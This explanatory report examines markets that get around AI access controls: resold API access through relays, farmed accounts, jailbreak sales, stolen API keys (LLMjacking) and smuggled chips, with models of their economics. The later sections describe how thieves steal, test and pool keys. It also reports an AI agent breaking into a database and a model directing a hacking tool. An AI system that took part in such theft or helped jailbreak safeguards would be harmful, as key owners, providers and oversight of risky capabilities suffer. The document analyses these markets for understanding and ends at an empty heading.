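# Markets that circumvent AI access controls: resold API access, farmed accounts, jailbreak services and smuggled chips

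## The restrictions and the markets they create

AI companies and governments limit who may use the most capable AI models and who may buy the chips they run on. A company may refuse customers in certain countries or ask for a passport before letting someone continue. The United States requires an export licence for advanced chips bound for China. Such rules and technical measures are access controls, and a trade whose value comes from getting around them is a circumvention market. These markets now sell stolen credentials, accounts registered in bulk, connections from blocked countries, ways to defeat a model's safeguards, and smuggled chips. Many of the buyers are ordinary people. *How to Buy Cheap Claude Tokens in China*, Qian's 2026 article for the newsletter ChinaTalk, describes professors, students, programmers and hobbyists who pay middlemen for models they cannot buy directly.

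### How customers reach a hosted model

The leading American models run on servers belonging to their developers or to cloud partners, and customers send requests over the internet. People usually open an account and type into a website or app. Programs use an API (application programming interface), which lets them send text to the model and get text back. The account holder creates an API key, a secret string that the program attaches to every request. The provider's servers match the key to an account, run the model and charge the account.

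API use is charged by the token, a fragment of text that is often a short word or part of a longer one. Anthropic, the American company behind the Claude models, priced its strongest ones at $8 per million tokens sent in and $40 per million sent back (*Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2*, 2026). Chatbot subscribers generally pay a flat monthly fee instead.

Because the model stays with the provider, the provider handles every request and can refuse it, record it, or close the account behind it. Anthropic's *Claude Mythos 5.2* lists 30 days of data retention for safety monitoring as the default condition of using that version, which is reserved for vetted organisations. A company that publishes a model's weights for download gives up this kind of control, and a chipmaker largely gives it up when it sells a chip.

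Providers can recognise a key or login, but they have to infer who is using it. Anyone with a valid key can use the model, and the bill goes to the key's owner. Most of the trade in model access exploits this uncertainty about who is using an account.

### Five kinds of restriction

The simplest control is the region block, in which a provider lists the countries it serves and refuses sign-ups and connections from the rest. *Real Money, Fake Models* (Zhang, Jiang and colleagues, 2026), an audit of resold model access, names China, Russia and Iran among the places from which developers cannot reach OpenAI's API directly. RTÉ reported that Anthropic excludes those three countries and North Korea. To register, a new Claude customer also needs a phone number, a credit card from outside China and a billing address that matches the card, according to Qian.

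A region block depends on where the customer is, so a Chinese company could once get around it through a subsidiary abroad. In September 2025, Anthropic's *Updating restrictions of sales to unsupported regions* closed that route by barring any organisation whose ownership puts it under control from a place Anthropic does not serve, wherever the organisation operates. This includes entities "more than 50% owned, directly or indirectly, by companies headquartered in unsupported regions". Anthropic said it was worried that Chinese law can compel a company to share data or cooperate with intelligence services, whatever its staff would prefer. It also feared that subsidiaries would use Claude for military applications or for distillation, which means training a model on the outputs of a stronger one. The rule looks harder to apply than a region block, since an API request does not show who owns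 the company that sent it.

Identity checks try to tie an account to a real person. Anthropic began asking some users for them in April 2026, and Qian calls Claude the first major consumer AI platform to check identity this closely. According to Anthropic's *Identity verification on Claude*, a prompt may appear when a user tries to reach certain capabilities, during routine "platform integrity checks", or as part of other safety and compliance measures. The user must then show a physical, government-issued photo ID and may have to take a live selfie. Scans, photocopies, mobile driving licences and student cards do not count. Someone verifying on behalf of an organisation also supplies its legal name, address and registration number. An outside firm, Persona, collects and holds the images, and Anthropic can view them there, for instance when it reviews an appeal. Qian wrote that she could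 still use Claude from mainland China without triggering the prompt.

Safeguards restrict what users may do with a model, and a gated version removes some of those safeguards for approved users only. Anthropic used both approaches when it released Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2, which are the same underlying model at the same price, on 9 November 2026. Anyone can buy Fable, which has safeguards that block or weaken its help with risky work in cybersecurity and biology. Mythos is for security teams and life scientists who apply through a verification programme. Because the two products differ in what users are permitted to do, a jailbreak, which is an input that gets past Fable's safeguards, would give the user something close to Mythos, at least for that request.

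*AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access to Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5*, by the law firm Greenberg Traurig, recounts how that possibility led the US government to order Anthropic in June 2026 to suspend foreign nationals' access to two earlier versions of these models, Fable 5 and Mythos 5. The order covered foreign nationals living in the United States and those on Anthropic's staff. The government was concerned about a possible jailbreak of Fable's cybersecurity safeguards, which Anthropic considered a narrow problem. Anthropic switched both models off for everyone on 12 June rather than try to sort its customers by nationality, and Fable 5 returned worldwide on 1 July. Greenberg Traurig calls this the first known use of US export controls against a particular frontier model.

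The last kind of restriction applies to hardware. Training and running large models takes specialised chips, and Nvidia, an American company, is the leading seller. Exporters who want to ship controlled chips to China must apply for a licence from the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), the US Commerce Department office that runs export controls. BIS reviews each application under a published policy, such as a "presumption of denial", which means the applicant should expect a refusal, or "case-by-case review", which leaves the outcome open.

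### The chip rules from 2022 to December 2026

The chip rules have changed direction several times. For events up to 2025, the timeline below follows *Diversion and resale* (2026), an estimate of chip smuggling by the research institute Epoch AI, and the history in Becher's *Trump Lifted the AI Chip Ban on China*.

- October 2022: the Commerce Department puts export controls on advanced chips, which cuts China off from Nvidia's A100.
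- October 2023: Commerce tightens and broadens the controls. Nvidia later sells China the H20, a chip that it designed to stay within them.
- April 2025: Commerce requires a licence for the H20 too, and sales halt. Epoch AI counts this among the incentives to smuggle.
- July 2025: the Trump administration reverses course and lets H20 sales resume, then announces a 15 percent fee on them. China restricts H20 imports from its own side.
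- January 2026: BIS moves the H200, a considerably stronger chip, from presumption of denial to case-by-case review.
- November 2026: Nvidia stops shipping H200s to China, and BIS extends its licensing to data centres abroad that serve Chinese companies.

BIS set out the conditions of the H200 decision in the Federal Register (2026). A chip's total processing performance, which combines its speed with the length of the numbers it works on, must be below 21,000. The H200 and AMD's MI325X are below that limit, but Nvidia's newer B200 is not. Shipments of a product to China and Macau may not exceed half of what American customers have received. An independent laboratory in the United States must test samples from each shipment, and the buyer must screen anyone who will use the chips remotely. BIS kept the presumption of denial for chips re-exported from third countries and for Chinese-owned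 firms outside China.

US approvals led to relatively few chip exports to China. By 11 May 2026, BIS had approved the sale of 879,868 H200-class chips to companies with Chinese ties, out of more than 3.4 million that Nvidia and AMD had asked to sell, according to a congressional report summarised in PBS News' *Bessent says no further restrictions are needed for Nvidia chip exports* (2026). But AsiaOne's *US official says Nvidia has begun shipping powerful H200 AI chips* (2026) reports that in July the head of BIS told Congress exports so far were "minimal". Beijing was also rationing imports. In August, James (2026), in *H200 AI GPUs finally reach China under case-by-case import licenses*, reported that it had cleared first deliveries to ByteDance and Tencent but wanted most of each company's allowance to stay outside the mainland. Nvidia sold $2.4 billion of licensed chips of this generation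 to China in its third quarter. Deccan Chronicle's *Nvidia Stops Selling AI Chips to China Despite US Approval* (2026) reports that it had stopped shipping them by 17 November, although it still held approvals.

As of early December 2026, a Chinese company can lawfully receive an H200 if both governments agree, but Nvidia is not sending any. The most advanced chips remain off limits. The newest restriction is an interim rule that took effect on 19 November. BIS (2026) presented it as a way to stop firms circumventing the chip controls through remote computing in third countries. According to the law firm Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026), anyone who ships controlled chips, anywhere in the world, now needs a licence if they know the chips will go to a data centre providing "significant" computing power to companies based in China or another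 country under a US arms embargo, or to those companies' subsidiaries. The threshold for "significant" is 12 million on the same performance measure, or roughly 760 of Nvidia's H100 chips, which score about 15,800 each.

The rule also requires licences for advanced chips going to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Brazil and Thailand, because BIS sees a high risk that chips sent there will be sent on to other countries. Qualifying American-based buyers are exempt. The rule formally repeals most of the AI Diffusion Rule, a worldwide licensing scheme from January 2025 that the Trump administration had declined to enforce. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said on 20 November that no further restrictions were needed.

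### The markets, and which of them break the law

Some of these trades are crimes almost anywhere. Someone who steals an API key and sells access to it defrauds the key's owner. The stolen key is valuable because it gets past several controls at once, since the requests appear to come from a paying customer who has already passed the checks. Chip smuggling, which arose from export licensing, is a crime under US law when it is wilful. The smuggler typically has a seemingly lawful buyer in a third country order the chips, then sends them on to China, a practice called diversion. Transit countries can also apply their own laws. Singapore has investigated Megaspeed, a local computing company, over potential false declarations about servers that passed through on their way to Malaysia, according to ABC News' *Trump administration moves to block China from indirect access* (2026).

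Identity checks create demand for account farming, which means opening or acquiring accounts in bulk. Pooling subscriptions or selling unused credit generally breaks the provider's terms but not the law. But Qian also describes suppliers who use stolen credit cards or forged documents, which is a crime regardless of the provider's terms.

Region blocks and ownership limits have produced the relay, a server in a permitted country that passes customers' requests to the model through accounts the relay controls. Chinese developers call it a transfer station, and Zhang and colleagues call it a shadow API. Reselling model access can be legitimate, and OpenRouter and Microsoft's Azure do it openly. Zhang and colleagues count a service as a shadow API only if it gets around regional limits, sells access on its own credentials and does not disclose its route to the model. Such relays violate providers'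 terms, which forbid reselling keys, and providers usually respond by suspending the account. China also requires AI services to register and pass a security assessment. Qian reports that most relays skip this and go unpunished, though the risk grows with the size of the business. Individuals who did not disclose a clear identity ran 15 of the 17 services that Zhang and colleagues identified.

Safeguards have led people to sell jailbreaks. Selling one breaks the model provider's terms, but whether it is also a crime depends on the country and, mostly, on what the seller and buyer do with it. A new rule can also quickly make a breach of terms a crime. While the June 2026 directive was in force, for example, giving a foreign national access to Fable 5 could have been an export offence if Anthropic had left the model running.

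Some of the chip trade is lawful where it happens. Epoch AI note that selling export-controlled chips is not illegal within China, so a dealer there can openly advertise chips that somebody else broke American law to deliver. A Chinese company could also rent time on restricted chips in, say, a Malaysian data centre. In April 2026 Epoch AI described this as still generally permitted, provided that the customer and the use were not themselves under sanctions or other restrictions. The November rule changes that for large installations, though it regulates the chips and not the rental contract. Data centres that already serve such customers above the threshold have 90 days from 19 November to obtain a licence, or they "face future export restrictions". In the rule, BIS also made claims about whether past arrangements of this kind were legal, which Morrison Foerster consider contestable.

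## Why circumvention pays: prices, costs and risk

Anyone who sells restricted chips or model access has to pay for the goods, for running and hiding the business and, some of the time, for getting caught. The trade is worth entering when the sale price covers all of this:

P > C + K + qF

P is the sale price, and C is what the seller pays to acquire the chips or the access. K is the cost of running the business and concealing it, including whatever the seller could have earned doing something else. The last term is the expected loss from enforcement. In it, q is the chance of getting caught, and F is what the seller loses if caught, such as confiscated stock, a fine or years in prison. A 10 percent chance of losing $1 million is an expected loss of $100,000.

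The reasoning goes back to the American economist Gary Becker, who assumed in *Crime and Punishment* (Becker, 1968) that people commit an offence if they expect more from it than from spending the same time and resources on something else. On this view, offenders have the same basic motives as everyone else but face different costs and benefits. Becker converted prison to money so that he could count it alongside fines, adding the earnings a prisoner forgoes to the value the prisoner places on lost freedom and consumption. So for the same prison term, F is larger for a well-paid executive than for a student who carries a few chips in a suitcase.

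If new sellers can enter freely, they undercut one another until the price barely covers the costs of the last seller to enter. The price gap, P − C, is then a rough estimate of what sellers think concealment and risk cost them. When supply is short, the gap also includes a scarcity premium, so it is only an upper limit on those costs.

### When an account pays for itself

Accounts need a slightly different version, because a seller earns from an account day by day until the provider closes it. Suppose an account costs A to set up and brings in r a day after running costs. Suppose also that the provider has the same chance b of closing it on any given day, which is the ban rate. The account earns r on its first day for certain, on its second with probability 1 − b, on its third with probability (1 − b)², and so on. These probabilities add up to 1/b, so the account lasts 1/b days on average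 and earns r/b in total. Setting it up pays if

r/b > A, which is the same as b < r/A

The break-even ban rate is therefore r/A. To take invented numbers, if an account costs $20 to set up and earns $5 a day, the break-even rate is 25 percent a day, at which the average account lasts four days and just earns back its $20. If a stricter identity check raises the set-up cost to $100 and revenue stays the same, the break-even rate drops to 5 percent, because the account now has to last 20 days. If the provider closed 10 percent of accounts a day, the average account would earn $50. A seller who spent $20 on each account would make $30 on it, while a seller who spent $100 would lose $50 and go out of business.

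Multiplying both sides by b gives r > bA. This is the entry condition again, on a daily basis, with the ban rate as the chance of getting caught and the price of a new account as the loss. Doubling the price of an account therefore reduces the seller's profit exactly as much as doubling the ban rate. The loss is also small, since a banned reseller typically only has to buy another account, whereas a convicted smuggler may face several years of legal costs.

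The constant ban rate is probably the weakest assumption here. A provider may catch most bad accounts in their first hours and hardly any afterwards, or it may notice that 500 accounts share a payment method and close them all at once. Even if the rate varies, daily revenue times average account lifetime still has to exceed the set-up cost. But that average does not capture the customers a seller may lose when all its accounts are closed together.

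A and r also change. Suppliers of identities can get better at passing a check, which lowers A again. A check that affects every seller at once lets those who remain charge more, which raises r and the ban rate they can tolerate.

### What a chip broker stands to gain and lose

A single chip deal can involve far more money. One broker in Epoch AI's table of known cases resold about 2,000 chips for $103 million, $53 million more than the manufacturer's price of roughly $50 million. If q were 25 percent, F would have to exceed $212 million ($53 million ÷ 0.25) before the deal stopped being worthwhile. Other costs would lower that figure only a little. Grunewald and Fist (2025), in *Countering AI Chip Smuggling Has Become a National Security Priority*, a working paper from the Center for a New American Security (CNAS), report that someone can usually set up a shell company online in hours or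 days for a few thousand dollars.

In theory, American law can impose losses of about this size. Grunewald and Fist think that several cases documented in 2024 could each have led to penalties of more than $200 million. But the calculation depends heavily on q. The 25 percent used here is Epoch AI's median assumption for the share of all diverted computing power that has been exposed, whether by an indictment or a newspaper investigation, so it is almost certainly not the right number for an individual seller. Epoch AI based the figure partly on detection rates for tax evasion (25 percent) and corporate fraud (33 percent), and allows for anything from 10 to 80 percent.

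A seller's chance of conviction could be much lower, because a journalist can expose a shipment without anyone going to court. Investigators who catch a repeat offender can also identify earlier shipments that nobody stopped, so a few arrests can account for a large share of the chips. If the broker's chance of conviction were 5 percent, F would have to exceed $1.06 billion.

Margins also differ a lot between deals. Another broker in the same table bought 4,800 H100 chips for $180 million and resold them for $230 million, a mark-up of 28 percent, compared with 106 percent in the $103 million deal. A third arranged an order for 2,400 H100s worth $120 million. All three brokers got about $50,000 per chip. The two mark-ups differed because the chips had cost about $25,000 each in the $103 million deal and $37,500 each in the $230 million deal. Epoch AI marks the $50 million purchase cost in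 the $103 million deal as approximate, so this comparison may be imprecise. It gives 1.5 to 2 times the manufacturer's price as a general range for resale, and both deals fall outside it.

The mark-up may also have to pay several people. A chip can pass through a front company, a freight handler and one or more dealers before it reaches its user, and each person's share has to justify their risk. Even so, the mark-up seems large enough to divide. CNAS estimates that the smugglers in three reported cases made about $140 million, while the US government's entire export enforcement budget for 2024 was $55 million. When the CNAS paper was written, a single American export control officer covered all of Southeast Asia and Australasia.

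The entry condition leaves out some things that matter to real brokers, including their attitude to risk. If the authorities doubled q to 50 percent and halved F to $106 million, qF would still be $53 million, but the deterrent effect could change. Becker showed that people who like risk are deterred more by a higher chance of conviction than by a proportionally heavier punishment, and that the reverse is true of people who dislike risk. Studies of seven American felonies found that the chance of conviction usually had the stronger effect, so Becker inferred that offenders on balance like risk. It is unclear whether that holds for chip brokers, who may have more in common with other traders than with burglars.

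Delay also favours the seller. Grunewald and Fist point out that uncovering what a shell company has been doing can take years of investigation, and the broker has the money in the meantime. Someone who discounts the future at 20 percent a year (another invented figure) would treat a $212 million loss five years away like an $85 million loss today. The size of the fine may also matter little if the company that owes it is a shell with an empty bank account. For the people behind it, F is then mostly the prospect of prison.

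That prospect depends on where they live. Chinese law and an agreement between the US and Chinese governments reportedly limit what BIS can investigate inside China, where selling controlled chips is legal. For a dealer in Shenzhen who never travels to a country that might extradite, q is close to zero and the condition reduces to P > C + K. The dealer still pays for the risk indirectly, because the smuggler who brought the chips in charges more to cover it.

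### How the price of smuggled chips has moved

Epoch AI's range of 1.5 to 2 times the manufacturer's price comes from a report on smuggling up to the end of 2025, but the premium varied considerably over that period. In June 2023, two vendors in a Shenzhen electronics market asked double the usual price for an A100, according to The Japan Times (2023). Grunewald and Fist concluded from press reports that smuggled chips in 2024 were "not substantially more expensive" than chips bought legally in the United States. GZERO Media's *When banned US chips are cheaper in China* describes a 2024 Financial Times investigation that found Chinese data centres were offering access to Nvidia chips for less than American data centres charged.

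Prices of Nvidia servers in China rose sharply in 2026. Industry sources quoted in The Standard's *Prices of Nvidia's B300 server at US$1 million in China* said supply had dried up after American prosecutors charged a co-founder of the server maker Supermicro in March, and they also cited strong demand from Chinese technology companies. Tom's Hardware's *China black market Nvidia prices rocket in wake of smuggling crackdown* reported that by June Chinese customs had frozen imports of chips that both governments had approved, and that buyers were paying up to $82,000 for servers built around the five-year-old A100, about three times the price in late 2025.

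In November, vendors in Shenzhen told the Washington Post that the price of a server with eight Nvidia B300 chips had risen from $2 million to more than $3 million in two months (Shalev, 2026, *Banned Nvidia Chips Are Still on Sale in Shenzhen*). The November price was five to six times the American price, according to *Export-banned Nvidia Blackwell B300 servers are openly for sale in China* (Ferreira, 2026).

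| Date | Product | Price in China | Price in the US | Ratio | Source |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| June 2023 | A100 chip | $20,000 | about $10,000 | 2 | The Japan Times |
| Late 2025 | B300 server | 4 million yuan (about $570,000) | about $500,000 | 1.1 | The Standard |
| April 2026 | B300 server | 7 million yuan ($1 million) | about $550,000 | 1.8 | The Standard |
| November 2026 | B300 server | $3 million to $3.4 million | $500,000 to $600,000 | 5 to 6 | Shalev; Ferreira |

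These are asking prices and traders' estimates, and the ratio of Chinese to American prices depends on which American price is used. TechSpot's *Nvidia's banned AI servers are selling for $1.1 million* gives about $400,000 for Nvidia's own B300 system, so the $1.1 million that traders were quoting in China was 2.75 times the American price. If the American price is The Standard's $550,000, the ratio falls to two.

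In late 2025, a smuggler who bought a B300 server at the American price and sold it for 4 million yuan had a surprisingly small margin, about $70,000, to cover freight, concealment, middlemen and risk. At a 25 percent chance of getting caught, a loss of $280,000 per server would have been enough to deter them. Since people did smuggle B300s, they must have thought the risk was small or found a way to buy below the quoted price. At the midpoint of the November prices, the gap is about $2.65 million per server, and the loss would have to be $10.6 million to deter a smuggler.

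So enforcement affects both sides of the condition. It raises q for everyone, and some sellers leave. If demand holds up, the shortage raises P for those who stay. The higher mark-up gives current and prospective sellers a stronger reason to take the risk, but it does not mean that more chips are getting through, and may well mean that fewer are.

The American rule of 19 November on data centres that serve Chinese companies may be widening the price gap between China and other countries. It removes a legal alternative to smuggling, which should push up prices inside China. Outside China, it seems to have left some owners with chips they no longer want. Stan (2026), in *US moves to ‘close off indirect access’ as Nvidia B300s hit resale*, reports that sellers are offering thousands of B300s originally meant for such data centres, and that rental prices in Asia have dipped. One of the people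 behind that account runs a marketplace for AI hardware, so he sees the offers first-hand but also has an interest in attracting buyers. If the glut lasts, it will lower C for anyone who buys these chips to divert them.

### Why resold model access is cheap

Resold model access usually costs much less than the provider charges. The relays that Qian describes sell Claude tokens to Chinese customers at a discount, even though a region block might be expected to make access scarcer and more expensive, as export controls do with chips.

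The difference lies in C. A diverted chip starts out as an ordinary purchase, so somebody has paid a server maker roughly the market price for it, and each further step adds cost. A reseller of model access often pays nothing like the list price. Suppose, with an invented discount, that a relay charges $8 per million output tokens for a model whose developer charges $40. If the relay paid the developer's price it would lose $32 on every million, so something else must make up the difference. There are several possibilities, and a relay can combine them:

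- Someone has stolen the API key.
- The provider is subsidising the usage without meaning to, for instance when a relay drains free trial credit or shares out a flat-rate subscription among many customers.
- The relay has switched models, so that the customer pays for an expensive model and gets answers from a cheap one.
- The relay keeps the customer's prompts and the model's answers and sells them, perhaps to a company that wants them for distillation.

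The last of these adds a second source of income. If the data sells for D, the entry condition becomes P + D > C + K + qF, and the relay could give access away if D is large enough.

A low price alone does not show that a region block has failed, because the block may be making every genuine connection more expensive to maintain while theft or fakery lowers the price by more. A reseller with stolen keys could undercut the provider even in a country with no block, and a customer who gets a cheap substitute for the model has not usefully got past the block. Measuring how much the block adds to the price would require comparing the price of verified access to the same model, obtained in the same way, inside and outside the blocked region.

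High chip prices could mean either that the controls are working or that Chinese companies can now earn more from each chip. The Standard's article has evidence for both. It cites a Morgan Stanley estimate that Chinese models' share of global token usage rose from 5 percent to 32 percent in the year to March 2026. That growth would have made computing power more valuable in China even if smuggling had not changed.

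### What the buyer weighs

The price a seller can charge depends on how much better the banned product is than the best legal one. Grunewald and Fist calculated in mid-2025 that the best banned chip was about seven times as powerful for training AI as the best chip exporters could legally send to China, and two to three times as powerful as the best Chinese chip. American chips also came with more mature software. Of 22 notable models developed entirely in China by 2025, only two were trained on Chinese chips.

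The United States will now license the H200, and the Institute for Progress, an American think tank, notes that Chinese buyers were reportedly being offered it for $27,000, somewhat less than the $30,000 to $34,000 it costs online in the United States. But Nvidia has stopped shipping the chip, so the lower price is little help to Chinese companies. Renting, the other main legal option, has also become harder. Downing (2026), in *Nvidia cracks down on overseas cloud AI GPU rentals for China*, reports that ten days before the November rule took effect, Nvidia was already pressing its partners abroad to keep 51 percent of their capacity for non-Chinese customers.

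Inside China, the rent for a B300 server reached 190,000 yuan a month in April, according to The Standard's sources. At that rate, about three years' rent would equal the 7 million yuan that a server then cost. Renting also keeps Nvidia hardware off a company's books, which matters to the many Chinese companies that fear American sanctions. Nvidia doesn't support or repair diverted servers, which further reduces what they are worth to a buyer.

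People who want a blocked model have easier alternatives, since Chinese companies such as Alibaba, Zhipu and MiniMax offer capable models. A relay can charge only for the advantage that customers see in Claude or GPT over those models. This competition limits relay prices, as do the relay's low supply costs.

Buyers also risk being cheated. Let V be what the genuine product is worth to the buyer and g the chance that the seller delivers it. If a fake is worth nothing, buying makes sense when gV − P is more than the buyer would gain from the best legal alternative. A market can therefore support more fraud when prices are low relative to what the product is worth to buyers. To use invented numbers again, suppose a programmer values a month of access at $100 and can get it for $20. Even if three sellers in ten are frauds, she comes out ahead on average as long as the legal alternative is worth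 less than $50 to her after paying for it. A company that values a server at $4 million and pays $3.2 million for it needs to be more than 80 percent sure of the seller, even if it has no alternative.

Grunewald and Fist found 132 listings for controlled chips on three Chinese websites and thought some were probably fake or offered counterfeits. But someone buying a server can test it before paying the full price. A relay's customer sees only text, and text from a cheaper model may look much the same. When buyers cannot tell the difference, an honest relay has to match the prices of dishonest ones while paying more for its supply, and it may be the first to close.

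## Stolen API keys and hijacked cloud accounts

Some resellers get their model access from stolen API keys. Researchers call this LLMjacking, from "LLM" (large language model) and "hijacking". *LLMjacking* (Brucato, 2024) introduced the term for an attack that the cloud security company Sysdig had observed. The term also covers hijacked accounts at cloud companies such as Amazon and, more loosely, AI servers that their owners have left open to the internet. Most of the public evidence comes from companies that sell protection against LLMjacking.

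### How a stolen key reaches the market

Developers sometimes publish code that contains keys, or leave keys in configuration files on servers that intruders later break into. The intruders in Brucato's case got in through outdated web software and found cloud credentials on the machine. Malware on a developer's laptop can also copy keys and saved logins, and thieves have recently hidden such malware in free software packages. Unit 42, the research and incident-response arm of the security company Palo Alto Networks, thinks the credentials stolen through these packages could supply relays for years. Some thieves now look specifically for AI keys. Check Point Research's *AI Threat Landscape Digest March-April 2026* (2026) describes an operation, running since September 2025, that searched configuration files for keys to Anthropic, OpenAI, Mistral and several other AI services.

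A key can also become valuable long after its owner published it. The accounting firm KPMG describes a default setting in Google Cloud that can let old, public keys for services such as Maps access Google's Gemini models once someone enables Gemini on the account.

It is hard to say how many working keys are in circulation, but Okta's *Signing in without actually signing in* provides a small sample. In August 2026, someone released data from 5,871 infected computers for free on Telegram. Okta, which sells login software, searched the data and found 24 API keys for AI services that still worked, about one for every 245 machines. Saved login sessions were more common, with 561 for Anthropic alone, 164 of which had not expired. A thief who loads a stolen session appears to be already logged in, so passwords and second factors do not protect the account. Vendors give away batches like this one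 to attract subscribers, so paying customers may well get fresher keys.

Thieves then use automated scripts to check which models each stolen credential can access and what its spending limit is, usually without running a real query. The script in Brucato's case could test credentials for ten services, including OpenAI, Anthropic, Mistral and the cloud platforms of Amazon, Microsoft and Google.

The operator of a relay pools working keys behind it. Customers get a password for the relay and never see the keys, so the operator can replace a dead key without telling them. Unit 42 handled cases where attackers connected exposed credentials to a relay within minutes. The key's owner may notice nothing until the bill arrives, since many providers set no limit on usage and charge at the end of a billing cycle.

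### From the first report to the DeepSeek proxies

By May 2024 Brucato had not yet seen a sale of access, but had found signs of relay software on the compromised accounts, which suggested that the intruders meant to sell it.

Sysdig's *The Growing Dangers of LLMjacking* (September 2024) had better evidence of what people did with the access, because some intruders had not checked whether the account was recording their prompts. About 95 percent of the content was role-play, much of it sexual. One user at a Russian university wanted Claude's help with a student project about a chatbot. Amazon restricts its services in Russia, so the stolen credentials let this user avoid the regional restrictions as well as the charges. Intruders had also begun to enable models that the account's owner never had.

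By early 2025, some sellers of stolen access were operating openly. Sysdig's *LLMjacking targets DeepSeek* (2025) reports more than 20 proxies, a common name for these relays. Their operators kept up with new releases. When the Chinese company DeepSeek released its R1 model on 20 January, one developer of proxy software added it the next day. One proxy already held 55 DeepSeek keys. By then, Microsoft had sued a group, later known as Storm-2139, that also used stolen keys.

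### Operation Bizarre Bazaar

*Operation Bizarre Bazaar* (Cohen and Fogel, 2026) describes a marketplace that appeared to handle every step itself, from finding and testing access to selling it. Cohen and Fogel published the report on 28 January 2026 for Pillar Security, which sells AI security products. Their evidence came from a honeypot, a decoy that imitated badly configured AI servers and recorded everyone who tried to use it. It logged 35,000 attack sessions over 40 days in December 2025 and January 2026. Cohen and Fogel give an average of 972 a day, which fits 36 days better than 40.

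Cohen and Fogel divide the operation into three parts. Bots scanned the internet for AI servers that did not require a password. Computers linked to the marketplace then tested those servers, typically two to eight hours after a public scan had listed them, to see which models they ran and how good the answers were. The marketplace offered access to more than 30 model providers for 40 to 60 percent below the usual price. It advertised on Discord and Telegram, took cryptocurrency and PayPal, and used a Dutch hosting service that had drawn thousands of abuse reports. Cohen and Fogel attribute the operation to one person with several aliases, partly because one of the aliases appeared in the greeting on the site's administration page. The marketplace was still running when they published.

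The marketplace was behind only some of the 35,000 sessions. Cohen and Fogel counted three groups of attackers, and by late January 60 percent of the traffic came from a separate campaign that was looking for ways into companies' files and databases. They found no confirmed link between that campaign and the marketplace, so the marketplace accounted for at most 40 percent of the traffic by then.

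The honeypot also does not show where the marketplace got most of its stock. It imitated servers that organisations run for themselves, which usually hold models whose weights anyone can download. *LLMjacking evolved* (Clark, 2026) cites a count of roughly 175,000 exposed servers running Ollama, a popular program for hosting models. But such a server cannot supply Claude or GPT unless its owner has connected it to a paid account. Stolen keys are the obvious source for the commercial models on the marketplace's list, though some of those listings could equally have been fake.

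Morin (2026), in *LLMjacking*, presented the operation as confirming Sysdig's 2024 prediction. Morin summarises Pillar's research and adds no new observations of the marketplace, so the evidence comes from one company's investigation.

### Who pays, and how much

Articles about LLMjacking often cite two figures together that come from different years and should not be compared: the $30 price of a stolen key and a daily loss of $46,000. *LLMjacking* (Chtatou, 2026), a blog post for a company that sells storage for keys and passwords, makes this comparison.

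Brucato calculated the $46,000 in May 2024. At the time, an Amazon customer could process up to 500,000 tokens a minute with Anthropic's Claude 2 in each region, at an average price of $0.016 per thousand tokens. A thief who used the whole quota in four regions, day and night, would cost the owner

500 × $0.016 × 60 × 24 × 4 = $46,080 a day

Brucato called this a worst case, and Clark still does, but Chtatou reports it as an actual loss. It isn't typical, though losses can be higher because newer models cost more. By September 2024, Sysdig estimated losses of over $100,000 a day for Claude 3 Opus.

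The $30 figure seems to come from the DeepSeek article of February 2025, where it was the price of 30 days' access to a proxy, not of a key. Sysdig captured that proxy's usage statistics after it had run for about four and a half days, by which time customers had used 2.2 billion tokens. The proxy's software calculated the cost as $21,868, but it priced every token at the lower input rate. Sysdig assumed equal amounts of input and output and got $49,596. The actual cost is probably closer to the lower figure, because chat programs usually resend the whole conversation with each new message, so input accumulates in a long role-play.

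The proxy was costing key owners between $4,800 and $10,800 a day. It listed 36 keys at the time, for an average of $130 to $300 per key a day, but the losses were not evenly shared. More than half the cost came from Claude 3 Opus, which the proxy reached through Amazon, and the proxy had only one Amazon key. If that key carried all the Opus traffic, its owner was losing between $2,800 and $8,500 a day. The proxy may also have used up other Amazon keys earlier in the week.

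The operator made far less than this. At $30 a month, the operator would have needed 4,800 to 10,800 subscribers to match what the victims were losing. The statistics showed 18 people using the proxy at the time.

Reported losses vary enormously:

| Loss | Over what period | Who lost it | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| more than $120 | one day | a mobile app developer who normally paid under 10 cents a day | KPMG |
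| $25,000 | not stated | a software architect | Okta |
| more than $82,000 | 48 hours | a three-person team in Mexico that normally paid $180 a month | KPMG |
| $600,000 in AI credits | not stated | an AI testing organisation | Okta |
| nearly $1 million | until discovery | a client or clients of Unit 42 | Unit 42 |

These cases became known largely because the bills were shockingly high, so they are a poor guide to the typical loss. Many thefts may cost only a few dollars because the key runs out of credit or its owner replaces it.

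Unit 42 reports that victims have very little recourse to recover the money. If a provider cancels the charges, it absorbs the computing cost itself. According to Okta, some providers now respond to signs of abuse by logging the user out and removing the saved payment card, which limits the damage for both the customer and the provider.

### Growth and new uses

Chtatou also writes that Sysdig documented a 376 percent increase in credential theft aimed at AI services between the last quarter of 2025 and the first quarter of 2026. The figure seems to have first appeared in this post, which is dated 26 February, more than a month before the first quarter ended, and does not link to a source. Neither Morin's overview for Sysdig, published two days earlier, nor Clark's article from June contains the number. Chtatou also does not explain whether the figure counts stolen keys, attempted logins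 or something else. It is not usable evidence without a count or a base, because a 376 percent increase could mean a rise from 5 cases to 24 or from 50,000 to 238,000.

Sysdig reported a tenfold rise in model requests in July 2024, based on about 85,000 requests it observed on Amazon's service. But 61,000 of those came in three hours on 11 July and another 15,000 on 24 July, so a couple of busy customers on one relay could have produced the whole increase. The number of internet addresses involved doubled over the first half of the year, which is better evidence that more people were taking part, although Sysdig measured it on a single set of credentials.

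Kaspersky's *LLM raiders and how to repel them* predicts that LLMjacking will reach industrial scale, by analogy with cryptojacking, the use of other people's computers to mine cryptocurrency without their permission. It reports that cryptojacking grew by 20 percent in 2025. LLMjacking has very likely grown too, given the dedicated tools and shopfronts that have appeared since 2024, but nobody seems to have measured how fast.

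In June 2026 Sysdig saw someone use an open model server to run an automated hacking tool, with the model making the decisions. Clark presents this as the next stage after resale, in which attackers use the stolen computing power themselves. This single tool was still in development and attacked only private practice systems, so Clark allows that its purpose may have been legitimate, even though taking the computing power was not. A month earlier Sysdig had documented an AI agent breaking into a real internal database, but could not see the model behind it. The shift is plausible because no provider checks the requests sent to an open server, but the evidence for it is thin so far.

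### What protects a key

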